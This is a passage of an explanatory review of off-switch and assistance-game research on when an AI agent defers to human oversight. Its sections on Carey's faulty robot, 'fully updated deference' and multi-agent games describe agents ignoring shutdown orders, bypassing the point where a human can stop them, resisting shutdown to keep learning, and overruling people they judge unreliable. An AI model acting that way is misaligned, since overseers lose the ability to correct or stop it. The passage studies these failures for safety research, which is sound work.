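The objection also has less force against Theorem 1 than against Good's theorem. A robot that has handed the decision to a rational human makes no further choice, so it doesn't matter how it would have updated on her answer. The proof of Theorem 1 does not mention updating. Neth accepts that when the human's answer takes effect automatically, a robot's reason to avoid deferring would be that the answer might mislead. Self-doubt matters when the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself, as an assistant does after asking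 a clarifying question.

### How large is the incentive?

By Theorem 1, the incentive is not negative, but it can be very small. It is easy to calculate when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

Two standard functions are needed. φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, which is e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x, or the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below x. Write U as m + sZ, so that U is positive when Z is above −m/s. The average of max(U, 0) has two parts. The constant m contributes m × Φ(m/s), because the probability that U is positive is Φ(m/s). The variable part sZ contributes s × φ(m/s), because the integral of zφ(z) from any point c upward is φ(c). With a rational human, waiting is therefore worth

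E[max(U, 0)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s).

The best alternative is worth m if m is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting it gives the same formula in both cases:

Δ = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s).

Here Φ(−|m|/s) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If she overruled it at random with the same probability, the robot would lose |m|·Φ(−|m|/s) on average. The term s·φ(m/s) is what the robot gains because she overrules it in the right cases.

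The table gives the values for s = 1:

| Mean m | Chance that the human refuses | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Incentive Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2 | 2.0085 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3 | 3.0004 | 0.0004 |

The incentive never turns negative, but it falls by a factor of about 200 between m = 1 and m = 3. At m = 3, the robot would stop asking if each question lost it a thousandth of a point. The incentive is the same at −m as at m, except that with a negative mean the robot's alternative to asking is to switch itself off. For a fixed mean, the incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty. At m = 1, it rises from 0.083 to about 0.40 when s rises from 1 to 2.

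A robot that keeps learning about someone's preferences will therefore have less and less reason to consult her. Russell accepts that it will eventually stop deferring, and distinguishes two ways this can happen. In the first, the robot started by giving some probability to her true preferences, so it will converge on them. She then loses nothing when it stops asking, because it does what she would have chosen.

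But suppose she values paperclips at 12 cents each, and the robot is certain that the value is between 25 and 75 cents. It will gradually become sure that the value is 25 cents, the closest value it considers possible, and will stop asking while it is still wrong. So in the long run, deference does depend on which candidate objectives the designers include. Russell proposes giving some probability to every logically possible preference, including preferences about things the designers never thought of, but in 2019 he knew of no working example of a robot that did this.

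### The cost of exaggerated uncertainty

Since a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to defer, a designer might deliberately make it less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in simulations where a designer builds a robot for a customer she hasn't met. The designer knows how customers' preferences vary, perhaps from market research, and the robot also receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can exaggerate the robot's uncertainty by making it treat the signal as noisier than it is. The robot's incentive to defer kept growing as its uncertainty increased, but its value to customers peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence and fell after that.

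One reason is that a robot has to know something about a person's preferences to make useful proposals. Suppose exactly one hotel in town suits Alice. She values a room there at 60 and a room anywhere else at −40. The robot has evidence that points to the right hotel 80% of the time, and it can make only one proposal. It could trust this evidence, or its designer could make it so uncertain that it ignores the evidence and picks a hotel at random.

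| | Trusts the evidence | Picks from 2 hotels at random | Picks from 10 hotels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Ask, and book if Alice agrees | 48 | 30 | 6 |
| Advantage of asking over booking | 8 | 20 | 36 |

The assistant that picks at random has much more to gain by asking than by booking outright, but it is less useful to Alice because her veto can block a bad hotel but can't find her a good one. With two hotels, ignoring the evidence lowers the value of asking from 48 to 30. With ten hotels, the value falls to 6. A milder exaggeration would reduce that value less, and in this example wouldn't reduce it at all as long as the assistant still proposed the hotel that its evidence favored.

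The simulations also showed that when the robot had more actions to choose from, creating a given incentive to defer meant losing more value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that incentives to allow human oversight will probably be harder to create as AI systems make more complex decisions.

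## What happens when the human's answer is unreliable?

Theorem 1 assumes that the human stops every harmful action and lets every useful one through. Real people misread proposals, answer in a hurry and change their minds. A robot that leaves the decision to such a person still avoids some harm, but it also gives up some useful actions. If it gives up enough of them, it does better on average by not asking.

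### Theorem 2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out this trade-off in their Theorem 2. As before, π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, and the robot's belief about U is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Its incentive to defer is

Δ = s² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × P(C).

π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. E[π′(U)] is the average slope over the robot's belief, which is large when the human's choices track value closely. The factor s² is the variance of the robot's belief, so close tracking matters more when the robot is less certain. C is the event that the human corrects the robot, either by refusing an action the robot expected to be good or by approving one it expected to be bad. The second term, |m| × P(C), is again the expected loss if corrections came at random.

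The proof uses a standard fact about normal distributions, that E[π(U) × U] = m × E[π(U)] + s² × E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of deferring. If m is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth m. Subtracting m from the value of deferring leaves s² × E[π′(U)] minus m times the chance of a refusal. If m is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so nothing is subtracted, and m × E[π(U)] is the loss from mistaken approvals.

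Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a "noisily rational" human, for whom

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

When β is close to 0, the human almost never errs, and when β is very large, her answers are close to random. In between, she errs mostly when little is at stake. Her probability of approving an action, π, rises with the action's value at a rate of π(1 − π)/β, so the robot's incentive to defer shrinks as she becomes noisier. The incentive also shrinks if she is too predictable. If she approves or refuses nearly everything, π(1 − π) is close to zero and the robot learns little from her answer.

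Their example of a human who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, so s is small. A toddler could hardly tell if something were wrong with the car's driving, and would be about as likely to press a big red off switch on a safe trip as on a dangerous one. The average slope is then near zero while corrections may be frequent, so Δ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

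The logistic curve gives no simple formula for Δ, but a similar model does. Suppose the human misjudges U by a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ, and approves if her estimate is positive. Writing k for √(s² + τ²), the average slope is φ(m/k)/k and the chance of a correction is Φ(−|m|/k). With s = 1, the incentive to defer is:

| Human's error τ | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
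| 0 | 0.399 | 0.083 | 0.0085 |
| 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.054 | −0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.282 | −0.020 | −0.054 |

A robot with no idea whether its action is good (m = 0) defers to anyone whose answers are even slightly informative. At m = 2, the robot is about 98% sure the action is good, and it no longer defers even when the human's error is half the size of the robot's uncertainty.

### The 1.2% threshold

Neth shows how little error it can take to stop a confident assistant from asking. His example is again the assistant that expects the hotel to be worth between −10 and 90 to Alice and gains only half a point by asking. Her answer now misleads with probability e, whether or not she would like the room. Two cases contribute to the value of deferring:

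- With probability 0.9 she would like the room, which is then worth 45 on average. She approves it with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 = 40.5 − 40.5e.
- With probability 0.1 she would dislike the room, which is then worth −5 on average. She approves it by mistake with probability e, which contributes 0.1 × e × (−5) = −0.5e.

Asking is therefore worth 40.5 − 41e, and booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is better only if e is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

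The same calculation works for any belief. Let G be the average benefit of the good cases, E[max(U, 0)], and let L be the average harm of the bad ones, E[max(−U, 0)]. Deferring is worth (1 − e) × G − e × L and acting is worth G − L, so deferring beats acting when

e < L / (G + L).

In Russell's original version, with values from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8. That assistant asks Alice as long as she is wrong less than 31% of the time. As an assistant grows more confident, L and the error rate it will tolerate both shrink. So, as Neth notes, one can construct an example like his for any error rate above zero.

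Alice's answer might be misleading because a bad connection turns a "yes" into a "no", or because she lies, deceives herself about what she wants, or answers strategically. Neth thinks engineers could perhaps fix the connection, but that the other causes are harder to remove.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, had already dropped the assumptions of a normal distribution and a logistic error curve. They model a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed. With only two choices, approve or refuse, any mistake means picking the option with the lower utility. Their result depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's reliability in each case.

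Separate reliabilities are useful because the two kinds of mistake can lower the value of deferring by very different amounts. In Neth's example, each percentage point of wrongful refusals lowers it by 0.405, while each point of wrongful approvals lowers it by 0.005. If Alice never refused a good room but approved every bad one, deferring would be worth 40, the same as booking outright. Nearly all of the incentive to stop asking comes from the chance that she will refuse a room she would have liked.

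Neth's threshold is also low because his Alice is as likely to err about a wonderful room as about a mediocre one. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin when the room is worth between −5 and 5 to her, and otherwise answers correctly. She is then wrong about 5% of proposals, four times Neth's threshold. But her mistakes lower the expected value of asking by only 0.125, to 40.375, so the assistant still asks.

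Relying on the five numbers would lead to the wrong choice here. Wängberg and colleagues multiply the chance of a mistake by the average stakes, which is exact only if mistakes are equally common at high and low stakes within the good cases and within the bad ones. For the coin-tossing Alice, their formula gives deferring a value of 39.25, below the 40 for booking. An error rate alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a robot should ask. Anyone measuring how often people approve the wrong thing would also need to record how much each mistake mattered.

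### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

Neth's distinction between learning an answer and deferring to it affects what the assistant does when answers can mislead. His assistant satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, but it can book the room after hearing Alice refuse only if her answer does not bind it.

| Error rate e | Bound by the answer | Hears it, then decides | Books without asking |
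|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 | 40 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 38.45 | 40 | 40 |

Below the threshold, the assistant that decides for itself does what Alice says, so the first two columns agree. At a 2% error rate, it books whatever she answers. Her refusals would still be right about 84% of the time, since she refuses 11.6% of proposals, and 9.8% of proposals are refused rooms that she does dislike. But following a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while ignoring a correct one loses only 5, so booking after a refusal is still worth about 2.8 on average.

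An assistant of this kind can consult people constantly without being under their control, because it has a reason to ask whenever the answer might change its mind but no reason to follow an answer that doesn't. Tests that only count how often an agent asks for permission would not show whether people control it.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

In the off-switch game, the robot's initial belief about U is taken as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that forms its beliefs by watching the same fallible human whose orders it may disobey. In each round, the human orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for booking a hotel might be price, comfort and distance from the station. The human knows the weights, and the robot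 infers them from her orders, assuming that she is noisily rational.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it earns, on average, over a robot that always obeys. They prove that the best robot acts on the posterior mean of the weights, and that its expected reward is never lower than the obedient robot's. It obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human errs, a robot can earn more than the obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying.

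In simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features, with weights and features drawn at random and β set to 2. As it learned, it earned more reward than the obedient robot and obeyed less, until it followed an order only when the order was the best action available. The robot could eventually improve more on the orders of noisier humans, but it also learned more slowly from them.

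*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds learning to the off-switch game. The human first sends the robot comparisons between options. In the paper's example, she says which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses these comparisons to form a probability distribution over her possible utility functions, then considers a new recipe. It can adopt the new recipe, keep the old one, or let her choose. Her comparisons and her final choice may both contain random errors.

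As in the original game, deferring to a human who makes no errors is never worse than the alternatives. If the human does make errors, a robot that is certain of her utility function will not defer to her. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but it is not sufficient, because an uncertain robot may still expect her errors to do more harm than she prevents. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a human who cannot distinguish between two options of nearly equal value.

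Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the utility function in one of four ways. A robot that kept only the most probable function never deferred. The other three methods kept track of uncertainty, with varying accuracy, and led to broadly similar decisions. They conclude that designers should avoid models, including standard neural networks, that predict what people want without a measure of confidence. This is good advice for anyone who wants a robot that can defer, but a robot with such a measure still won't defer if it is confident and thinks the human is unreliable.

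A person can also look unreliable without making mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove in their later paper on incomplete preferences that this happens when someone must choose between options she cannot compare. A robot that mistakes the resulting reversals in her choices for errors has less reason to defer to her, even on questions where she knows exactly what she wants.

### When the robot's model is wrong

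So far, the robot has had an accurate model of the human, but Milli and colleagues also tested inaccurate ones. They first gave the robot a model with the wrong number of features. Suppose Alice chooses hotels partly by whether they have step-free entrances, but her assistant knows only about price, comfort and distance. Some of her orders will make no sense to the assistant, so it will treat them as mistakes.

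In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than the right model would have, and it still learned to outperform blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

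A wrong estimate of the human's rationality affected two kinds of robot differently. The robot that is best under a correct model combines her orders with its prior. If it overestimates her noise, it relies too little on her orders. A simpler robot ignores the prior and picks the weights that make her orders most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If this robot overestimates her noise, it scales up all of its estimated weights by the same factor, so its ranking of actions and its behavior stay the same.

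The simpler robot is also at least as likely to obey its first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights, because it obeys whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues used this to build a test for missing features. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the check fails too often, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than the same robot without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

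Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a test catches only the kind of error it was designed to catch. ("CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) He imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, which it always carries out in the bad way. It sees the human order this action every time, predicts her perfectly and passes the test. Once it starts choosing for itself, it does the bad thing forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

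Carey's main example is a small game in which a bold action is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and a safe action is worth 1 either way. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot think the bold action is worth 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The faulty robot has the right prior over θ and assumes that the human nearly always gives the best order. But it takes the bold action whatever it learns about θ, because it thinks that action is worth at least 2.

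There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in all other cases, so the expected value is negative whatever orders she gives.

Adding a shutdown command, worth 0, does not help. The faulty robot thinks continuing is better than shutting down for both values of θ, so it must interpret the command as one of the human's rare mistakes. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot carries out the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the first step of the bold action and then stops, earning 0, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot has a reason to bypass the point where she can give the command if it finds a way to do so.

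The fault in this game is in the reward function, but Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". For example, an assistant that is sure the hotel is worth between 5 and 90 to Alice will treat every refusal as a mistake. Like Russell's robot with the wrong range of paperclip values, it can never learn the truth. The theorems about deference don't apply when the robot's model is badly wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that has verifiable code and works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

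### When is it right to overrule a person?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether disobedience in such agents is a feature (citing Milli and colleagues) or a bug (citing Carey). Disobedience can be a feature when the human's instruction is a mistake. For example, a self-driving car should not stop on the highway because a toddler pressed a button. Similarly, if Alice's answer is probably a slip, an assistant that overrules it may serve her better than one that obeys.

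A robot that might overrule people will not necessarily ignore them when the stakes are high. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how worried they are. Many agents would want to comply, because even a small increase in the probability of catastrophe outweighs the benefit of finishing the task.

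Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 99.9% chance of being worth 45 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −10,000. The expected gain G is then about 45 and the expected loss L is 10, so by the threshold formula the robot will defer to a human who is wrong up to 18% of the time. If she is wrong 10% of the time, more than 99% of her refusals will be mistakes, but the robot should still obey each one.

But the robot obeys only because it gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.1%. If its designers left that outcome out, L would be zero and the robot would overrule every refusal from a human who was ever wrong. Neth makes this point in reply to the objection that a robot should sometimes overrule people. He grants that this looks acceptable if the robot has a reasonable prior, but says it can look very bad if the prior is strange. He borrows a case from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop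 climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubts people's answers enough, it will go ahead without asking.

The off-switch game was meant to make such cases safe without designers having to specify the right objective. Neth argues that once answers can mislead, designers need the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard to specify. Thorstad's argument still depends on the prior, because it works only for agents that take the possibility of catastrophe seriously and care about what people want, but it shows that the prior need not be exactly right. In the example above, any probability of catastrophe from about 0.05% to 0.4% would make the robot defer to someone who is wrong 10% of the time.

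A designer could try to avoid the problem by making the robot believe that people never err. Milli and colleagues' result implies that a robot with that belief and an otherwise correct model would always obey. Neth doubts that this would work in practice, because an agent that rules out misleading signals from people would do badly at many useful tasks. One of his examples is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and often deceive one another.

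The robot also can't simply learn from experience how reliable people are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and her rationality from her behavior without adding assumptions about how the two are related. An Alice who loves expensive hotels but always picks the wrong option behaves exactly like an Alice who hates them and always picks the right one. A robot that sees her refuse an expensive room therefore needs some view of her reliability before it can interpret the refusal.

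## What happens when the agent knows more than the human or can learn elsewhere?

Theorem 1 assumes that the human in the off-switch game never errs. It also assumes that she knows exactly what the action is worth, that her decision is the robot's only source of information about its worth, and that there is only one robot. If any of these additional assumptions fails, the robot may have less reason to defer to her, and sometimes it has a reason to bypass her.

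### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In this game, an AI assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant can still act, switch itself off, or wait for her decision, and both still receive the same payoff. The human is rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

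In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
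| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human refuses to run the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and approves it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average.

These answers are always wrong for legacy code, which she rejects on the version where it works and approves on the version where it fails. Waiting is therefore worth −0.5 with legacy code, while running it immediately is worth 1. With modern code her answers are always right, so waiting is worth 2.5 and running it immediately is worth 0. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to wait with modern code, which is worth 1.75 on average. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human because she can't see which kind of code she is approving.

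Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the assistant's best policies if the human observes everything relevant that the assistant observes, as in the original off-switch game. If the assistant observes everything relevant that the human observes, it never needs to wait.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can lead the assistant to consult her less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit. If she can see the full version number, the assistant does best by running one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

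### Why a little communication can reduce deference

One remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it knows. In the file example, if the assistant can say "legacy" or "modern", she approves exactly the right cases, and always waiting is worth 2. More generally, an assistant that can report everything it has observed loses nothing by always waiting.

But Garber and colleagues also prove that a more limited channel can make an assistant wait less than it would with no channel. The game below simplifies the one in their proof and raises one payoff to break a tie. The assistant knows which of three scripts it has, and the human knows which of four computers she has. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

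| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Computer 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without messages, the agent's best policy is always to wait. The human then approves only on computer 4, which gives an average of 5. Running script C without asking would lower the average to 4.9.

Now suppose the assistant can send only one of two words with its request. Confusing A with B loses a lot of value, so it uses a different word for each. If it also asked about C, it would have to reuse one of those words, and the human could no longer respond correctly to both scripts that shared it. Running C without asking is worth 6.6 on average, compared with 6.5 for the best policy that always waits. With a third word, always waiting is best again, at 6.9.

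Both results depend on a difference in knowledge, which is realistic. A coding agent may have read thousands of files that its user has never opened. A two-word limit is unrealistic for an agent that can write whole reports, but the user's time and expertise also limit what she can learn from one. How often real situations have payoffs like these is less clear, and Garber and colleagues leave that question open. Their results also concern the best joint policy, which is computationally hard to find in general, so real agents may not follow it.

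In these games, bypassing the human is good for her because the payoff is hers. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not be good for her in practice, because a payoff function can leave out part of what she wants.

Private knowledge can also lead to harm that both sides would want to avoid. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket. A fast grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it if the robot asked. Since asking would lower the payoff without changing her decision, the robot goes ahead, and the load will probably fall.

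The failure depends on her not treating the robot's question as evidence, because she would stop the grasp if she understood it as a warning. It also depends on the robot having only two options, to proceed or to ask. In the off-switch game, the robot could cancel the action without asking.

### When the agent can learn from another source

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their model. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

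Suppose the robot can observe evidence S before it decides, without losing any utility. Deciding alone is then worth E[max(E[U | S], 0)] instead of max(E[U], 0). By Good's theorem, the new value is at least as high. Deferring to a rational human who knows U is still worth E[max(U, 0)], so the incentive to defer shrinks or stays the same. If S reveals whether U is positive, the incentive disappears.

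In the earlier example, the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, booking is worth 10, and asking is worth 18. Suppose her old hotel reviews would show whether the hotel's value is above or below 10. The assistant would book if it is above, where the average is 35, and not if it is below, where the average is −15. Using the reviews is therefore worth 17.5, only 0.5 less than asking Alice.

Having another source of information cannot make deference worse than deciding alone if the human is always right and asking is free. But it makes deference much more fragile, which is why *The Veto Variable* calls deference "hostage to the information architecture". With the reviews, the assistant would leave the decision to Alice only if her answers misled it less than about 2% of the time, compared with 31% without them.

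The argument applies only if the agent has another source that is easy to consult, available before the decision, and nearly as informative as the human. Agents that can read someone's email and files often meet the first two conditions. Whether the sources are informative enough depends on the question. Old reviews may reveal a great deal about Alice's taste in hotels, but little about a kind of trip she has never taken. Under Russell's own proposal, machines would probably have other sources, since they would learn from everything people have written or filmed.

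Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers the limiting case of this argument, in which an agent has learned all it can about its objective and has no informational reason left to defer. An agent that foresees this may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then pursue the objective it arrives at. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure which color that is. Even after learning the color, it would still plan to fill the universe with paperclips. The argument assumes that the agent can learn more by staying on, and it matters most when the agent's prior leads it to the wrong objective.

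### When the agent can influence what it learns

So far, the agent has learned about an objective that its actions cannot change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* considers agents whose learning rule lets their actions change the objective. In its running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and maximizes expected reward by asking the mother.

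The child would ask her even if asking lost the child 1 point under both goals, because 9 is still more than 1. A learning rule is "riggable" if the agent can push its expected outcome in a chosen direction, as the child does here.

Such an agent may also avoid asking. The paper tests this in a small grid where the agent can collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but its learning rule keeps the two goals equally likely until it asks. It therefore collects the money without asking, for an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor goal, its score is −0.1.

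These failures occur because the rule treats an answer as making a goal correct. In an assistance game, the human's preferences are fixed in advance and her answer is only evidence about them. An agent that knew what both parents would say would already have taken their answers into account, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question. If an agent had talked someone into an answer, it would give that answer less weight, as long as it modeled its own influence correctly.

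The paper proposes defining the goal by a fact that the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now could write that function itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if the goal were instead the function that the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on. In the grid experiments, an agent that used the answer the mother would have given under a fixed default policy avoided these failures.

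However, the paper adds that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This makes the problem realistic, since people usually want to be able to correct a system's goals once it is in use. The examples exaggerate how easily an agent can exploit this, because the child knows both answers in advance and accepts either as final.

### Several agents with one overseer

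Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that agents that would each defer when alone may not defer when other agents are involved. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or wait for the manager's decision. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the profits each campaign would make alone.

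Each agent has a normal belief about each campaign, with a standard deviation of 1. It expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true profits but is noisily rational, with β = 1. Each cell gives the profit that agent 1 expects, followed by the profit that agent 2 expects:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
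| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching, because the manager might otherwise run only agent 2's campaign. Agent 2 then does better by launching too. Both launching is the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomizes, although both would expect more profit if both waited.

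Agrawal and colleagues derive a test for whether an agent will defer to a noisily rational human. An agent whose belief has mean m and standard deviation s prefers to wait as long as |m| is below s²/(2β). For either campaign alone, |m| is 0.48, just below the limit of 0.5, so the agent prefers to wait.

When agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign would add 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ to the joint profit. This equals 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is now only 0.16, so agent 1 launches. If the joint profit were u₁ + u₂, agent 1's campaign would add u₁ whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with such additive payoffs, agents that each defer alone also defer as a group.

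This failure also requires a fallible human. If the manager always chose the most profitable option open to her, waiting would never be worse than launching or scrapping, whatever the other agent did. In the example, if β were below about 0.4, neither agent would launch in response to the other's launch.

Shared budgets and imperfect managers are common, so the payoffs and the errors are realistic. The beliefs are less realistic, because each agent knows the other holds the opposite opinion and neither changes its mind. The agents also choose simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. In the example, each agent is close to the point where it would stop deferring even if it were the only agent, but Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining payoffs.

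Uncertainty can also keep a pair of agents under supervision. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that share their beliefs about the human's preferences and about how often she chooses rationally. The agents could be two industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources to process. For some combinations of beliefs, both agents ask her. When they are also unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one becomes more willing to ask as she becomes less rational.

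## How much can asking or waiting cost before the agent stops doing it?

Asking Alice about the hotel takes some of her time, and someone else may take the room before she answers. So far, the example has not included these drawbacks. A confident agent expects to gain so little by asking that even a small drawback can lead it to book without asking her.

### A condition for asking

Consider an agent that would act if it could not ask. Whether it should ask first depends on six quantities:

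- p is the probability that the action is bad, meaning worse than doing nothing.
- L is the average loss if the action is bad.
- G is the average gain if the action is good.
- h is the probability that the human stops a bad action.
- f is the probability that she stops a good one.
- c is the cost of asking.

Here G and L are the averages within the good and bad cases. In the earlier threshold formula, they were those averages multiplied by the probability of each case.

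Acting at once is worth (1 − p)G − pL. If the agent asks and abides by the answer, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − f and a bad one with probability 1 − h. Asking is therefore worth (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − h)L − c. Subtracting the first value from the second shows that asking beats acting when

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·G > c.

The first term is the expected harm the human prevents, and the second is the expected benefit she blocks. Wängberg and colleagues make the same comparison with c = 0. An agent that would otherwise do nothing should ask when (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − h)L is greater than c.

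In Neth's hotel example, p is 0.1, L is 5 and G is 45. Alice's answer misleads with probability e, so h = 1 − e and f = e. The left side of the condition is then 0.5(1 − e) − 40.5e, or 0.5 − 41e. If asking is free, the threshold for e is again 1.2%. If asking costs 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.6%. If asking costs 0.5 or more, the assistant books without asking even if Alice never makes a mistake.

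With a perfect human, the agent will accept any cost of asking or waiting below Δ, which shrinks quickly in the earlier table of incentives for a normally distributed belief. When the mean is one standard deviation above zero, Δ is about 8% of the action's expected value. At two standard deviations it is about 0.4%, and at three about 0.01%. If the action is expected to save someone an eight-hour working day, the agent will ask only if asking takes less than about 40 minutes of that person's time in the first case, two minutes in the second and four seconds in the third.

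A small chance of a very large loss makes an agent willing to give up much more value to ask or wait. The earlier robot's plan has a 0.1% chance of being worth −10,000 and is otherwise worth 45. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the left side is 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 0.1 × 45, or about 4.5. The robot would give up as much as about 13% of the plan's expected value, even though it is more confident that its action is good than an agent at two standard deviations.

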